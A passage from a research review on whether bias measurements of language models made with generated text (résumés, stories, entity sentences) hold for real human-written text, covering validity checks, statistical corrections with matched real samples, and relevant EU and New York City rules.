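Jaipersaud and colleagues argue that GPT-4 couldn't favour GPT's writing because it never saw the stories, which is true if the main text is right. Their argument covers style but not the meaning of the labels. Suppose GPT models associate charm with power. If asked for a powerful character, GPT might write a charming one. Gemini would then list "charming", and GPT-4 would choose "high" for power, matching the answer key even if a human reader disagreed. This kind of shared error mattered most in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

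If the appendix is right, GPT read stories that GPT models had partly written, which could help it notice the intended traits. Gemini's judgement of the lists would be independent, but the lists would already reflect any advantage GPT had.

The appendix version would also make the trade-off between fairness and accuracy harder to interpret. Gemini would read the stories in the direct method and GPT would read them in the word-list method, so a difference between the methods could come from the models rather than from the use of word lists. In the main text's version, Gemini reads the stories in both methods, although GPT-4 still chooses the labels in one of them.

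Reporting the results separately for stories by GPT and by Claude would help under either account. If GPT's involvement inflates the accuracy of the word-list method, that method should have a larger advantage over the direct method on GPT's stories than on Claude's. The same breakdown would show whether the accuracy gap between women and men depends on which model wrote the stories.

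## Do bias scores from generated text hold for real text?

The patterns a generator tends to produce matter less if a test gives the same score on text that people wrote. The most direct check is to run the same test on both kinds of text and compare the results. The best such comparisons show that a model can favour the same names in generated sentences as in real ones. They provide much less evidence about how strong the preference is, and results often change when researchers change the task or the rest of the prompt.

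### The same names in generated and real sentences

Elbouanani and colleagues tested their method on four collections of real text. They replaced the name in each real sentence with a placeholder, filled it with many names, and had a model classify each version. They then repeated this with sentences GPT-5.1 had written for the same task.

Their bias score starts from the probabilities the model gives to each label:

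s(e, t) = Σ w(l) · P(l | e, t)

Here e is the name, t is the sentence, and w(l) is the weight of label l. For sentiment, "positive" counts 3, "neutral" 2 and "negative" 1. If the model gives these labels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the raw score is 2.5. The next step compares that name with all the others in the same sentence:

δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores across all names. The final bias score for a name is its average δ over all the sentences. A positive score means that the name tends to get better labels than other names do in identical sentences.

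The researchers then calculated the correlation between the names' scores in real and generated text. Their main results cover Llama 3 70B with and without training to follow instructions, and an appendix adds five smaller or similar-sized models. They tested each model in English, Russian and Chinese.

| Real text | Names swapped | Sentences | Correlation, two main models | Correlation, all seven models |
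|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-TSC, news | Politicians | 500 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.70–0.98 |
| MAD-TSC, news | Parties | 500 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.73–0.98 |
| P-Stance, tweets | Politicians | 593 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.59–0.95 |
| FinEntity, financial text | Companies | 383 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.73–0.95 |
| LIAR, fact-checked claims | News sources | 1,200 | 0.74–0.97 | 0.57–0.97 |

These correlations are high for such varied material. A researcher studying which politicians a model favours when it classifies news sentences would get much the same list from generated text. But the agreement was usually weaker for the instruction-trained version of Llama, which people are more likely to use. In English, instruction training lowered the correlation in four of the five comparisons, including from 0.94 to 0.80 for companies.

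### What the correlations leave out

A correlation shows whether names keep their relative positions, but not whether the differences between them are equally large in real and generated text. Suppose three politicians get raw scores of 1.98, 2.00 and 2.02 in a real sentence, and 1.80, 2.00 and 2.20 in a generated one. The scores differ by ten times as much in the generated sentence, but δ is −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size.

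Elbouanani and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rewrite some of the real sentences to remove details that suited only certain names, such as a gender, a place or a specific policy. The same model wrote the generated text, so the rewriting could have made the two sets more alike. Repeating the comparison with only the real sentences that needed no rewriting would show how much the rewriting affects the results.

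The rewriting was reasonable, because a sentence about "her" tax plan makes little sense with Donald Trump's name in it. But real news includes both the name and the details. A politician's name might affect a model's output differently when the text also mentions the party, the country and the plan.

The claims in LIAR raise a different problem, because the method works only if the correct label can be determined from the sentence alone. In one LIAR sentence, X says a poll found majority support for a gold standard. It is impossible to tell from the sentence whether that is true, so it is sensible to consider whether X is a reliable source. The score may therefore count some ordinary use of evidence as bias.

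None of the four collections tests countries, so the main audit's finding that models favour Sweden (+0.62) over North Korea (−1.26) comes only from generated sentences. So do its results on tasks such as judging a politician's leadership or a company's financial risk. Elbouanani and colleagues warn against applying their results to open-ended writing and leave open whether a longer text would strengthen or weaken the biases.

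### When a hiring prompt becomes more realistic

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can look fair in a simple test and unfair in a more detailed one. They asked models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs and varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

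The realistic version added a company's name, the job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows averages over the four instructions when the company was Meta. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model recommended more interviews for Black applicants or for women.

| Model | Interview rate, simple → realistic | Racial gap | Gender gap |
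|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% → 59% | 1.1 → 6.6 | 3.8 → 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 68% | 1.1 → 8.9 | 1.1 → 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% → 49% | 0.5 → 8.4 | 0.7 → 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% → 53% | −0.7 → 10.3 | 0.9 → 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% → 40% | 1.9 → 11.6 | −0.3 → 6.8 |

The largest average gap was about 12 points. Two other Gemma models had smaller racial gaps, of two to four points. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants and women, and they stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity.

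This is strong evidence against trusting a bare prompt, but it doesn't compare generated text with human text. The two versions differed in the material around the résumés, but the published interview rates imply that both used real résumés.

The realistic prompts also led the models to accept fewer applicants, which by itself makes a bias easier to see. If a model accepts nearly everyone, a small advantage can change few decisions. In the realistic test, Mistral accepted 34% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants, a difference of about 0.49 in log odds. In the simple test, it accepted 86% of white applicants. The same difference in log odds would put the rate for Black applicants at 91% there, a gap of five points instead of twelve.

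That explains part of the change, but the actual gap in the simple test was only two points. The same calculation for Gemini also predicts a gap of about five points, but the actual gap was half a point. So the added details seem to have both exposed the preference and strengthened it.

Gemini's other results fit this explanation. When it had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its racial gap under the Meta prompt almost disappeared, and it accepted 87% of applicants. The researchers then told it to accept only about the top 10%. Its interview rate fell to 47%, and the gap returned at about seven points. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the gap.

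More detailed prompts don't always produce more bias, however. With General Motors as the employer and the instruction to be selective, Mistral's racial gap was 5.7 points, half the gap under the Meta prompt. A tester can't assume that bias will be lowest with a simple prompt and highest with a detailed one.

### A correction that did transfer

One result from the same study supports using generated text. Karvonen and Marks used model-written scenarios from the earlier study of Claude 2.0 to find how other models represent race and gender internally. They then used what they learned to reduce bias on real résumés.

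As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over scenarios about Black people and over scenarios about white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that separates the two groups. For one characteristic, the correction is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the groups. Every text therefore ends up at the same neutral point on that direction, whatever the applicant's name.

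The correction reduced Mistral's racial gap under the Meta prompt from 11.6 points in favour of Black applicants to 0.6 points in favour of white ones. It also worked when the cue was membership of a college's alumni network. Mistral had favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges by 7.6 points, and the correction left a gap of about one point in the opposite direction.

The correction was learned from generated scenarios and works on real résumés, so the two must activate some of the same internal features. A score from generated text still might not have predicted the 11.6-point gap, because the model can represent race the same way in both settings but use it in only one. As a side effect, the correction raised Gemma 3 12B's overall interview rate under the Meta prompt from 53% to 67%.

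### Short tests and longer writing

Lum and colleagues changed the task more radically, comparing a standard short test with three kinds of longer writing, which they call RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". The short test gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities that the next word is male or female. In the longer tasks, the model writes bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and passages for people learning English. All four tests use the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

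For each occupation, let p(m) and p(f) be the shares of male and female results, and let p(s) and p(a) be the shares that match and contradict the stereotype. The study then averages three quantities over the occupations:

neutrality = mean of |p(m) − p(f)|

skew = mean of (p(m) − p(f))

stereotype = mean of (p(s) − p(a))

A model that makes every character a woman scores 1, −1 and 0 on the three measures. A model that follows the gender stereotype for every occupation on the list, making every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, scores 1, 0 and 1. The two models tie on neutrality but differ on the other two measures, so the choice of measure can decide which one looks more biased.

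The table shows how well the ranking of models on the short test matched their ranking on each longer task.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The least-biased model in each of the nine longer evaluations (three tasks with three measures each) differed from the one in the corresponding short test.

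This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only seven models were given both kinds of test, all of them versions of Llama 2 or Flan-PaLM. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.12 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. The failure to agree on the least-biased model is also unsurprising, since random, independent choices would have a 25% chance, (6/7)⁹, of producing no match in nine attempts.

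The study supports Lum and colleagues' conclusion that nobody has yet shown short tests to be good proxies for bias in real use, but it doesn't prove that such tests are useless. The longer tasks were hardly better at predicting one another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A developer who tested a model's bedtime stories for bias would therefore have learned little about bias in its English lessons.

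None of these tasks used test texts written by people, and the researchers say they haven't validated the longer ones as realistic. RUTEd provides evidence about whether bias scores carry over from one task to another, but not about whether generated and human text give different results on the same task.

### Generated and real cases side by side

A study of hiring gives a closer comparison. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the model Command-R write 525 résumés, using real ones as examples, and took another 1,175 from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Four embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, ranked the résumés by their similarity to job advertisements.

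The researchers then altered the shortlisted résumés and measured how many dropped off the shortlist:

exclusion = shortlisted résumés that fall below the cutoff after the change / all shortlisted résumés

| Change to the résumé | Generated résumés | Real résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Name suggests another gender | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Name suggests another race | 31.7% | 25.4% |
| Spaces replace line breaks | 28.0% | 15.4% |

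Seshadri and colleagues describe the patterns in the real and generated résumés as similar, but the effects were larger in the generated ones. Changing a name had about a quarter more effect, and changing the spacing had nearly twice the effect.

They suggest that the generated résumés were more alike, with a heavy focus on technology. This would matter in a ranking because, if the résumés' scores are also closer together, a name that lowers scores by the same amount can push more résumés off the shortlist. Suppose the last résumé on the shortlist has a similarity score of 0.80, and changing the name lowers it to 0.78. It loses its place if the next résumé has a score of 0.79, but keeps it if the next résumé has 0.70.

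High exclusion isn't necessarily evidence of racial or gender bias, because replacing one white woman's name with another had about as much effect as changing the race or gender. The ranking systems' sensitivity to small edits was largely what carried over from generated to real résumés. The two sets also covered different occupations, since the real résumés included fields such as construction and fitness. A cleaner comparison would pair each real résumé with a generated one for a person with the same job and experience.

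By contrast, *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found a larger effect in criminal cases based on real defendants' records than in invented ones. The cases based on records used the defendants' charges, ages and previous offences. Changing the name or race altered GPT-5.2's decision in 7.5% of 200 such cases, compared with 3.7% of invented criminal cases. The paper therefore suggests that its invented cases give a conservative estimate of real bias.

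The evidence for a difference between the real records and the invented cases is thin, because their 95% intervals (4.6–12.0% and 1.4–9.1%) overlap heavily. Both intervals include 5%, which is roughly how often decisions changed when the researchers altered only punctuation or a single synonym. The 3.7% comes from eleven models combined, so GPT-5.2 may differ from the others. The facts in these cases were real, but the researchers assembled the descriptions themselves, so the result is weak evidence about documents that people write in court.

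Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, also expect artificial cases to understate bias, though they didn't test this. They built résumés from official job descriptions, and argue that real ones vary in language and style with the writer's group. That is plausible, but swapping the name on a real résumé wouldn't necessarily reveal bias from these differences, because the style is the same in both versions and its own effect cancels out. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare résumés by people from different groups, whose experience may also differ.

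Some studies combine real and generated text. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, started with 60 real résumés and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in a standard Japanese format. Five models then scored the résumés under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the models. Earlier studies in English had also found a preference for women, so the direction of the bias stayed the same across a change of language, format and writer. The study had no résumés written by Japanese applicants, so it can't show whether Claude's rewriting changed the size of the effect.

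In medicine, *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) notes that much of the research relies on clinicians' descriptions or short invented cases. It describes one study in which GPT-4 wrote the cases and exaggerated links between certain illnesses and demographic groups. In another, researchers changed the gender of patients and their partners in published cases of eating disorders, then had a model assess the cases. Comparing these results wouldn't show whether bias scores from generated text hold for real text, because the first study measured bias in what a model writes and the second measured bias in how a model judges. The exam questions that Purkayastha and colleagues used are closer to real cases in that people wrote them, but they are not patients' notes.

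### Why the results differ

The high correlations for politicians and the low ones for RUTEd may look contradictory, but they rank different things. Elbouanani and colleagues compare names within one model, while Lum and colleagues compare models with one another. Suppose two models both favour Sweden over Algeria, with these differences in their raw scores:

| | Generated text | Real text |
|---|---|---|
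| Model A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both models rank the countries the same way in both kinds of text, but A looks more biased than B in the generated text and less biased in the real text. Someone could therefore rely on the generated test to learn which countries a model favours, but would pick the wrong model if they used it to choose the less biased one.

The cue matters as well. Models have read a great deal about Donald Trump and Microsoft, so these names can produce strong and repeatable effects. A first name on a résumé is only a hint about a person's group, and its effect may be small compared with the noise. Noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying biases match perfectly:

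observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, meaning the share of their variance that isn't noise. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 1 will appear as 0.5. Studies may therefore differ partly because they measured each bias with different precision.

Tasks also differ in how easily bias can change the answer. Each entity sentence has one correct label, but whether to interview a fairly good applicant is a judgement with no single correct answer. A bias that rarely changes the labels could therefore change many interview decisions.

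The effect of text length is harder to assess. The entity study used single sentences, while the hiring study used full résumés and, in the realistic version, a long description of the company. But Meta's description also introduced ideas about high performance. To separate the effect of length from that of content, a researcher could instead use an equally long passage on a neutral subject, such as the history of the office building. If the gap still appeared, length or distraction would be a better explanation than the company's culture.

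The choice of statistic can reverse a conclusion. Nghiem and colleagues had models summarise each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Another model then scored the applicant from 1 to 10. If the applicant reaches a given pass mark under k of the eight names, the share of name pairs with different outcomes is k(8 − k)/28. With three passes, for example, 15 of the 28 pairs differ.

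When GPT-4o mini scored the full résumés, average scores differed significantly between groups, and 5.6% of pairs had different outcomes at a pass mark of 6. When it saw only the summary's final sentence, which assessed the applicant's fit for the job, the group differences were no longer significant, but the share of pairs with different outcomes rose to 8.8%. An auditor would therefore conclude that bias had fallen if they compared group averages, but that it had risen if they compared individual decisions. Tests on generated and real text can conflict in the same way if one measures averages and the other counts changed decisions.

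Results also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations of models. A test of an older model on generated text and a test of its successor on real text could therefore find opposite biases even if both were accurate.

ImPortPrompts stories, like the entity sentences, are meant to leave no doubt about the correct label. But their demographic cues aren't famous names, and the main result is the size of a drop in accuracy, so high correlations for politicians and companies give little reason to expect the same six-point drop for women in human-written fiction.

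## How can builders check that a score reflects bias in real use?

A test can give the same score on generated and real text without measuring bias. For instance, a model that makes many comprehension errors may score badly on both without favouring any group. Builders therefore need to check what a score measures as well as whether it holds for the texts people write.

### Do bias benchmarks agree with one another?

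In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety-related concepts such as bias and refusal. Their main analysis uses 48 of the benchmarks. It excludes four that barely separated the best models from the typical one, and four whose rankings depended on whether models used the required answer format.

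Researchers have adapted two checks from the social sciences. In a convergent check, they look for strong correlations between tests of the same concept, and in a discriminant check, for weaker correlations between tests of different concepts. For example, two tests of gender bias should rank models in roughly the same order, and neither ranking should closely match a ranking by mathematical skill.

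The capability benchmarks passed the convergent check but mostly failed the discriminant one. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge tests. The bias benchmarks included DiscrimEval, the questions Tamkin and colleagues wrote about loans, jobs and other decisions. These benchmarks did badly on the convergent check, and many of the correlations between their rankings were close to zero or negative. A company that picked the least biased model on one of them might find that it ranked among the most biased on another.

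A benchmark's design also affected how it ranked models more than the group it covered did. If a benchmark's gender questions measured gender bias in general, they should rank models much as another benchmark's gender questions do. Desai and colleagues found that the rankings were more likely to match those from the same benchmark's questions about race. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between variants of one benchmark than between different benchmarks about the same group. Some agreement between variants is reasonable, since a model that mistreats one group may mistreat others. It is more worrying that a result for women on one benchmark poorly predicts the result for women on another.

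Scoring methods had a similar influence. Whether two benchmarks matched in their use of a judge model strongly predicted their correlation (coefficient 0.53), but whether they shared a concept did not (−0.06). Agreement between two generated datasets is therefore weak evidence if both rely on judge models.

### Bias or reasoning?

*BBQ* produces two scores, one for accuracy and one for how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. Developers usually report accuracy. BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

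Yet *BBQ* accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 ignoring signs (95% interval 0.07–0.23). A typical question helps explain why. The model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy can therefore rise from one model to the next because reasoning has improved, with no change in how the model treats men and women.

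In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, the model uses details about a person, including race and gender, to predict whether they earn more than $50,000. The score is the difference in predictions between groups. This creates a similar problem, because a model that knows more about actual inequality may predict larger differences and so look more biased.

These results don't prove that *BBQ* accuracy measures only reasoning. The bias benchmarks agree so weakly with one another that a capability can easily look like a better match. Generally strong models also tend to do well on many tests, and the analysis doesn't adjust for that. The pattern is at least stable across release dates, with a difference of 0.12 among models released before October 2024 and 0.18 among later ones.

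Weak agreement between tests can also be legitimate, because bias may have several dimensions. Desai and colleagues draw a comparison with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It combines five signs that need not correlate, yet it is still useful. A model might likewise favour women when it screens résumés but write stories in which women depend on men, so two good tests would disagree about it. The researchers therefore treat a weak correlation as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark. It is also a reason for builders to make narrower claims, since "the model recommends more men than women for interviews" is easier to defend than "the model has a gender bias".

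### Comparing a new dataset with released scores

Desai and colleagues released their models' outputs and scores, so a builder doesn't have to repeat the whole study, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips. The builder can run some of the same models on the new dataset, rank them by the new score, and correlate that ranking with the released rankings for bias, reasoning and comprehension.

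For ImPortPrompts, accuracy at labelling characters would almost certainly rise with reading comprehension. The gap in accuracy between men and women is a better measure of bias, but it can also depend on ability, because a model that labels 99% of women correctly can't be more than one point worse on women than on men. If the models with the smallest gaps also have the best reading comprehension, the dataset needs harder stories before anyone can treat a small gap as evidence of fairness.

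The number of models limits the precision of such a comparison. With 20 models, an observed rank correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.78. With all 53, the interval is about 0.26 to 0.68. Even that interval is too narrow, because the 53 models come from only 31 families, and related models tend to behave alike.

A builder can learn more by measuring two biases, each in two ways, a design that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959. Suppose the builder ranks models by their gender gap and by their race gap, in both generated and real stories. If the gender rankings from generated and real stories correlate at 0.7, while the gender and race rankings from generated stories correlate at 0.3, the score depends more on which bias is measured than on the kind of text. If the correlations are reversed, the score mainly reflects how models respond to generated stories.

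### From a claim to a real sample

Correlations between rankings can't show how large a bias is in one system, so a builder has to test that system on its own task. Such testing is uncommon. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

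Suppose a hospital group uses a language model to recommend which nursing applicants to interview, and wants to know whether the model favours men. The builder of the test should first write down the claim that the score is meant to support. *From Prompts to Constructs* explains that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The same test letters could therefore support a claim about names but not one about writing style.

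The builder could check a claim such as "When this model, with this prompt, reads cover letters sent to our hospitals in 2026, changing a woman's name and pronouns to a man's changes the recommendation rate by less than one percentage point." This claim specifies the system, the demographic cue, the target population and the smallest gap that matters. The builder should set that threshold before seeing any results, and should also list what the claim leaves out, such as the effect of career breaks.

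Several generators then write letters to the same full set of specifications, so differences in jobs or qualifications can't explain why one generator's letters produce a larger gap than another's. A rewriting model turns each woman's letter into a man's. Suppose the hospital's model recommends the men's versions more often, by 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points for letters from three generators. The average gap is 2.5 points, and the spread shows that the result depends partly on which generator wrote the letters.

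The next step is a placebo rewrite, in which the rewriting model turns each letter into one from a different woman. If this raises recommendations by 0.5 points, perhaps because the model also polishes the prose, the remaining gender gap is 2 points.

The builder should count the texts rejected at every stage, by generator and by group, including any letters that the hospital's model refuses to assess. Scoring the rejected letters is also useful. If 2,000 accepted letters have a gap of 2 points and 400 rejected ones have a gap of 8, the gap across all 2,400 is 3. Some of the rejected letters may be nonsense, so 3 isn't necessarily the better figure, but readers should know that the filter changed the result.

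Finally, the builder draws a random sample of real letters from the target population. For each letter, a generator writes a counterpart of the same length from the same facts, such as the job, qualifications and experience. The builder shouldn't give the generator the real letter's wording, because the generator might copy the features that distinguish real text from generated text. Both letters then go through the same filters, rewrites and scoring.

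Some real letters can't go through this process. For example, if an applicant describes returning from maternity leave, the builder can't change her to a man without also changing her work history. Leaving out such letters narrows what the builder can claim, so the builder should report how many were left out.

The same check would take more work for ImPortPrompts, because stories that people wrote for their own purposes have no assigned labels. Several readers would have to label the characters in each story before anyone could measure a model's accuracy.

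### Correcting the score with real text

The matched letters can also correct the generated score. Suppose 2,000 generated letters show a gap of 2 points in favour of men. In a separate set of 100 matched pairs, the gap is on average 3 points larger for the real letter than for its generated counterpart. The corrected estimate is

corrected gap = generated gap + average of (real gap − generated gap) in the matched pairs = 2 + 3 = 5 points.

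An estimate from the real letters alone can be too high or too low because of which jobs and applicants were sampled. Suppose the real letters have an average gap of 5.4 points and their counterparts have a gap of 2.4. The counterparts' gap is 0.4 points larger than the gap in the main generated set, which suggests that the sample happened to include jobs or applicants that produce larger gaps. The correction allows for this by lowering the estimate from 5.4 to 5.0.

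Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method behind this calculation in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a small set of trusted measurements with many predictions from a model. Its confidence intervals are valid however poor the predictions are, and they narrow as the predictions improve. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, describes the estimate as the average prediction over a large sample plus a correction, computed from the trusted data, for bias in the predictions. In the hospital example, the gap for a generated letter serves as the prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method in fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology, so using it for bias scores is an adaptation.

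The precision of the corrected gap depends on both samples:

standard error = √(s_G² / N + s_D² / n)

Here N is the number of letters in the main generated set, n is the number of matched pairs, s_G is the standard deviation of the gap among generated letters, and s_D is the standard deviation of the difference within matched pairs. Each letter has its own gap because the hospital's model gives a probability of recommending each version. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points in both kinds of text, and the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 15 points. With 2,000 generated letters, the 95% margins of error are as follows.

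| Matched real letters | Real letters alone | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±7.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 100 | ±3.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 400 | ±2.0 points | ±1.7 points |
| 1,600 | ±1.0 point | ±1.1 points |

With 25 pairs, a corrected gap of 5 points has an interval of about −1 to 11, so the builder couldn't be confident that the model favours men. With 100 pairs, the interval is about 2 to 8. Generating 20,000 letters instead of 2,000 would hardly help, reducing the margin for 100 pairs only from 3.1 to 3.0 points.

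The uncorrected score has a much narrower interval, 1.1 to 2.9, but that interval applies only to letters like those the generators write. The best estimate for real letters lies well outside it.

Generated text improves precision only if the model responds to it much as it responds to the matching real text. When the standard deviations are equal and generated letters are unlimited, the correction beats real letters alone only if the gaps within real pairs and the gaps within their matching generated pairs have a correlation above 0.5. With the correction, 100 real letters give the same precision as 500 real letters alone if the correlation is 0.9, but only the precision of 50 if it is zero.

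A builder can avoid that loss by giving generated text less weight when the correlation is low. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes a related method that uses synthetic data only to reduce the variance of an estimate from real data.

### What the correction assumes

The real letters have to be a random sample of the population the claim covers. A hundred letters from one manager won't represent the whole hospital group. The letters also have to be independent, because ten from the same applicant provide less information than ten from different applicants.

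The counterparts must come from the same process as the main generated set, with the same generators, filters and mix of jobs. Otherwise, the 0.4-point adjustment in the example might correct for a difference that the builder created. If the mix of jobs differs from that in real applications, the builder can correct the gap separately for each type of job and weight the results by each job's share of real applications. For example, if ward nurses send 80% of the letters and have a corrected gap of 4 points, and managers send 20% and have a corrected gap of 9 points, the overall gap is 5 points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a stratified version of the method, which Fisch and colleagues developed for evaluating language models.

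A correction also applies only to the model, prompt and cue that the builder tested. If the hospital switches to a newer model, the 3-point difference may change.

For builders who have no real text for a new task, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* proposes using earlier tasks to estimate the difference between real and synthetic results. This requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning the new task is in effect another random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones.

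Suppose the hospital group has measured the gap in both real and generated letters for 39 other jobs, and the real gap minus the generated gap ranges from −1 to 6 points. If the new job is exchangeable with those, its difference has a 95% chance of falling within that range, because only two of its 40 equally likely ranks, the lowest and the highest, are outside it. A generated gap of 2 points would then imply a real gap between 1 and 8 points. The calculation ignores noise in the earlier comparisons, and exchangeability is hard to justify if the new job attracts very different applicants or uses another prompt.

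The same paper describes an alternative that keeps the synthetic estimate but widens the interval enough to cover the real answer sufficiently often. In the hospital example, the estimate would stay at 2 points with a wide margin, instead of moving to 5. For builders who only want to test whether a gap exists, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) gives a framework for adding synthetic data to a significance test while controlling the error rate.

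### What the law requires

In Europe, testers have to consider synthetic data before they use sensitive personal data to look for bias. Data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, but not gender or age. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias.

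*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved that exception from Article 10(5) of the Act to a new Article 4a. It also extended the exception, which had covered only providers of high-risk systems, to organisations that use those systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply. The first is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", cannot do the job effectively. The organisation must also limit re-use of the data, control and document access to it, not share it with other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why other data would not have been enough.

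Article 4a sets no numerical standard for when synthetic data is inadequate. A matched sample that shows a large difference between real and generated text would be useful evidence. The hospital could often collect one without recording anyone's ethnicity, by changing the names on real letters, though the letters are still personal data and some may mention an applicant's health or religion. The hospital would need to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the model rejects more actual applicants from a minority, and Article 4a would then apply. Its rules on sharing and deletion would prevent the hospital from publishing those records as a benchmark or keeping them indefinitely to test future models.

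Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and address any they find. For hiring systems, this duty applies from 2 December 2027. It is separate from the wider exception, which doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

New York City prefers real data for bias audits of hiring tools. Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) still presents the law as the city's measure against discrimination by such tools.

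According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, an audit must use historical data from actual use of the tool. An auditor may use test data only if there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor obtained or developed them, but DCWP sets no specific requirements for test data or statistical significance. Generated résumés could therefore qualify without any placebo, check of the labels or comparison with real résumés.

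Auditors are not allowed to infer the demographics of real applicants, from their names for instance, but the guidance doesn't discuss invented applicants whose group a builder has assigned. Auditors are allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so generated résumés could help cover groups that are rare among past applicants.

An audit with historical data and a test with counterfactual pairs measure different things. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 45% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Suppose the tool penalises career breaks, and more women than men have them. A counterfactual test that changes only the name on a résumé leaves the career break in place, so it could give a ratio close to 1 even if the generated résumés were perfectly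 realistic.

A builder would need information about real applicants to reproduce the historical ratio, because the invented men and women would have to have career breaks at realistic rates. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a poor result, whichever data the auditor uses, although other laws against discrimination still apply.
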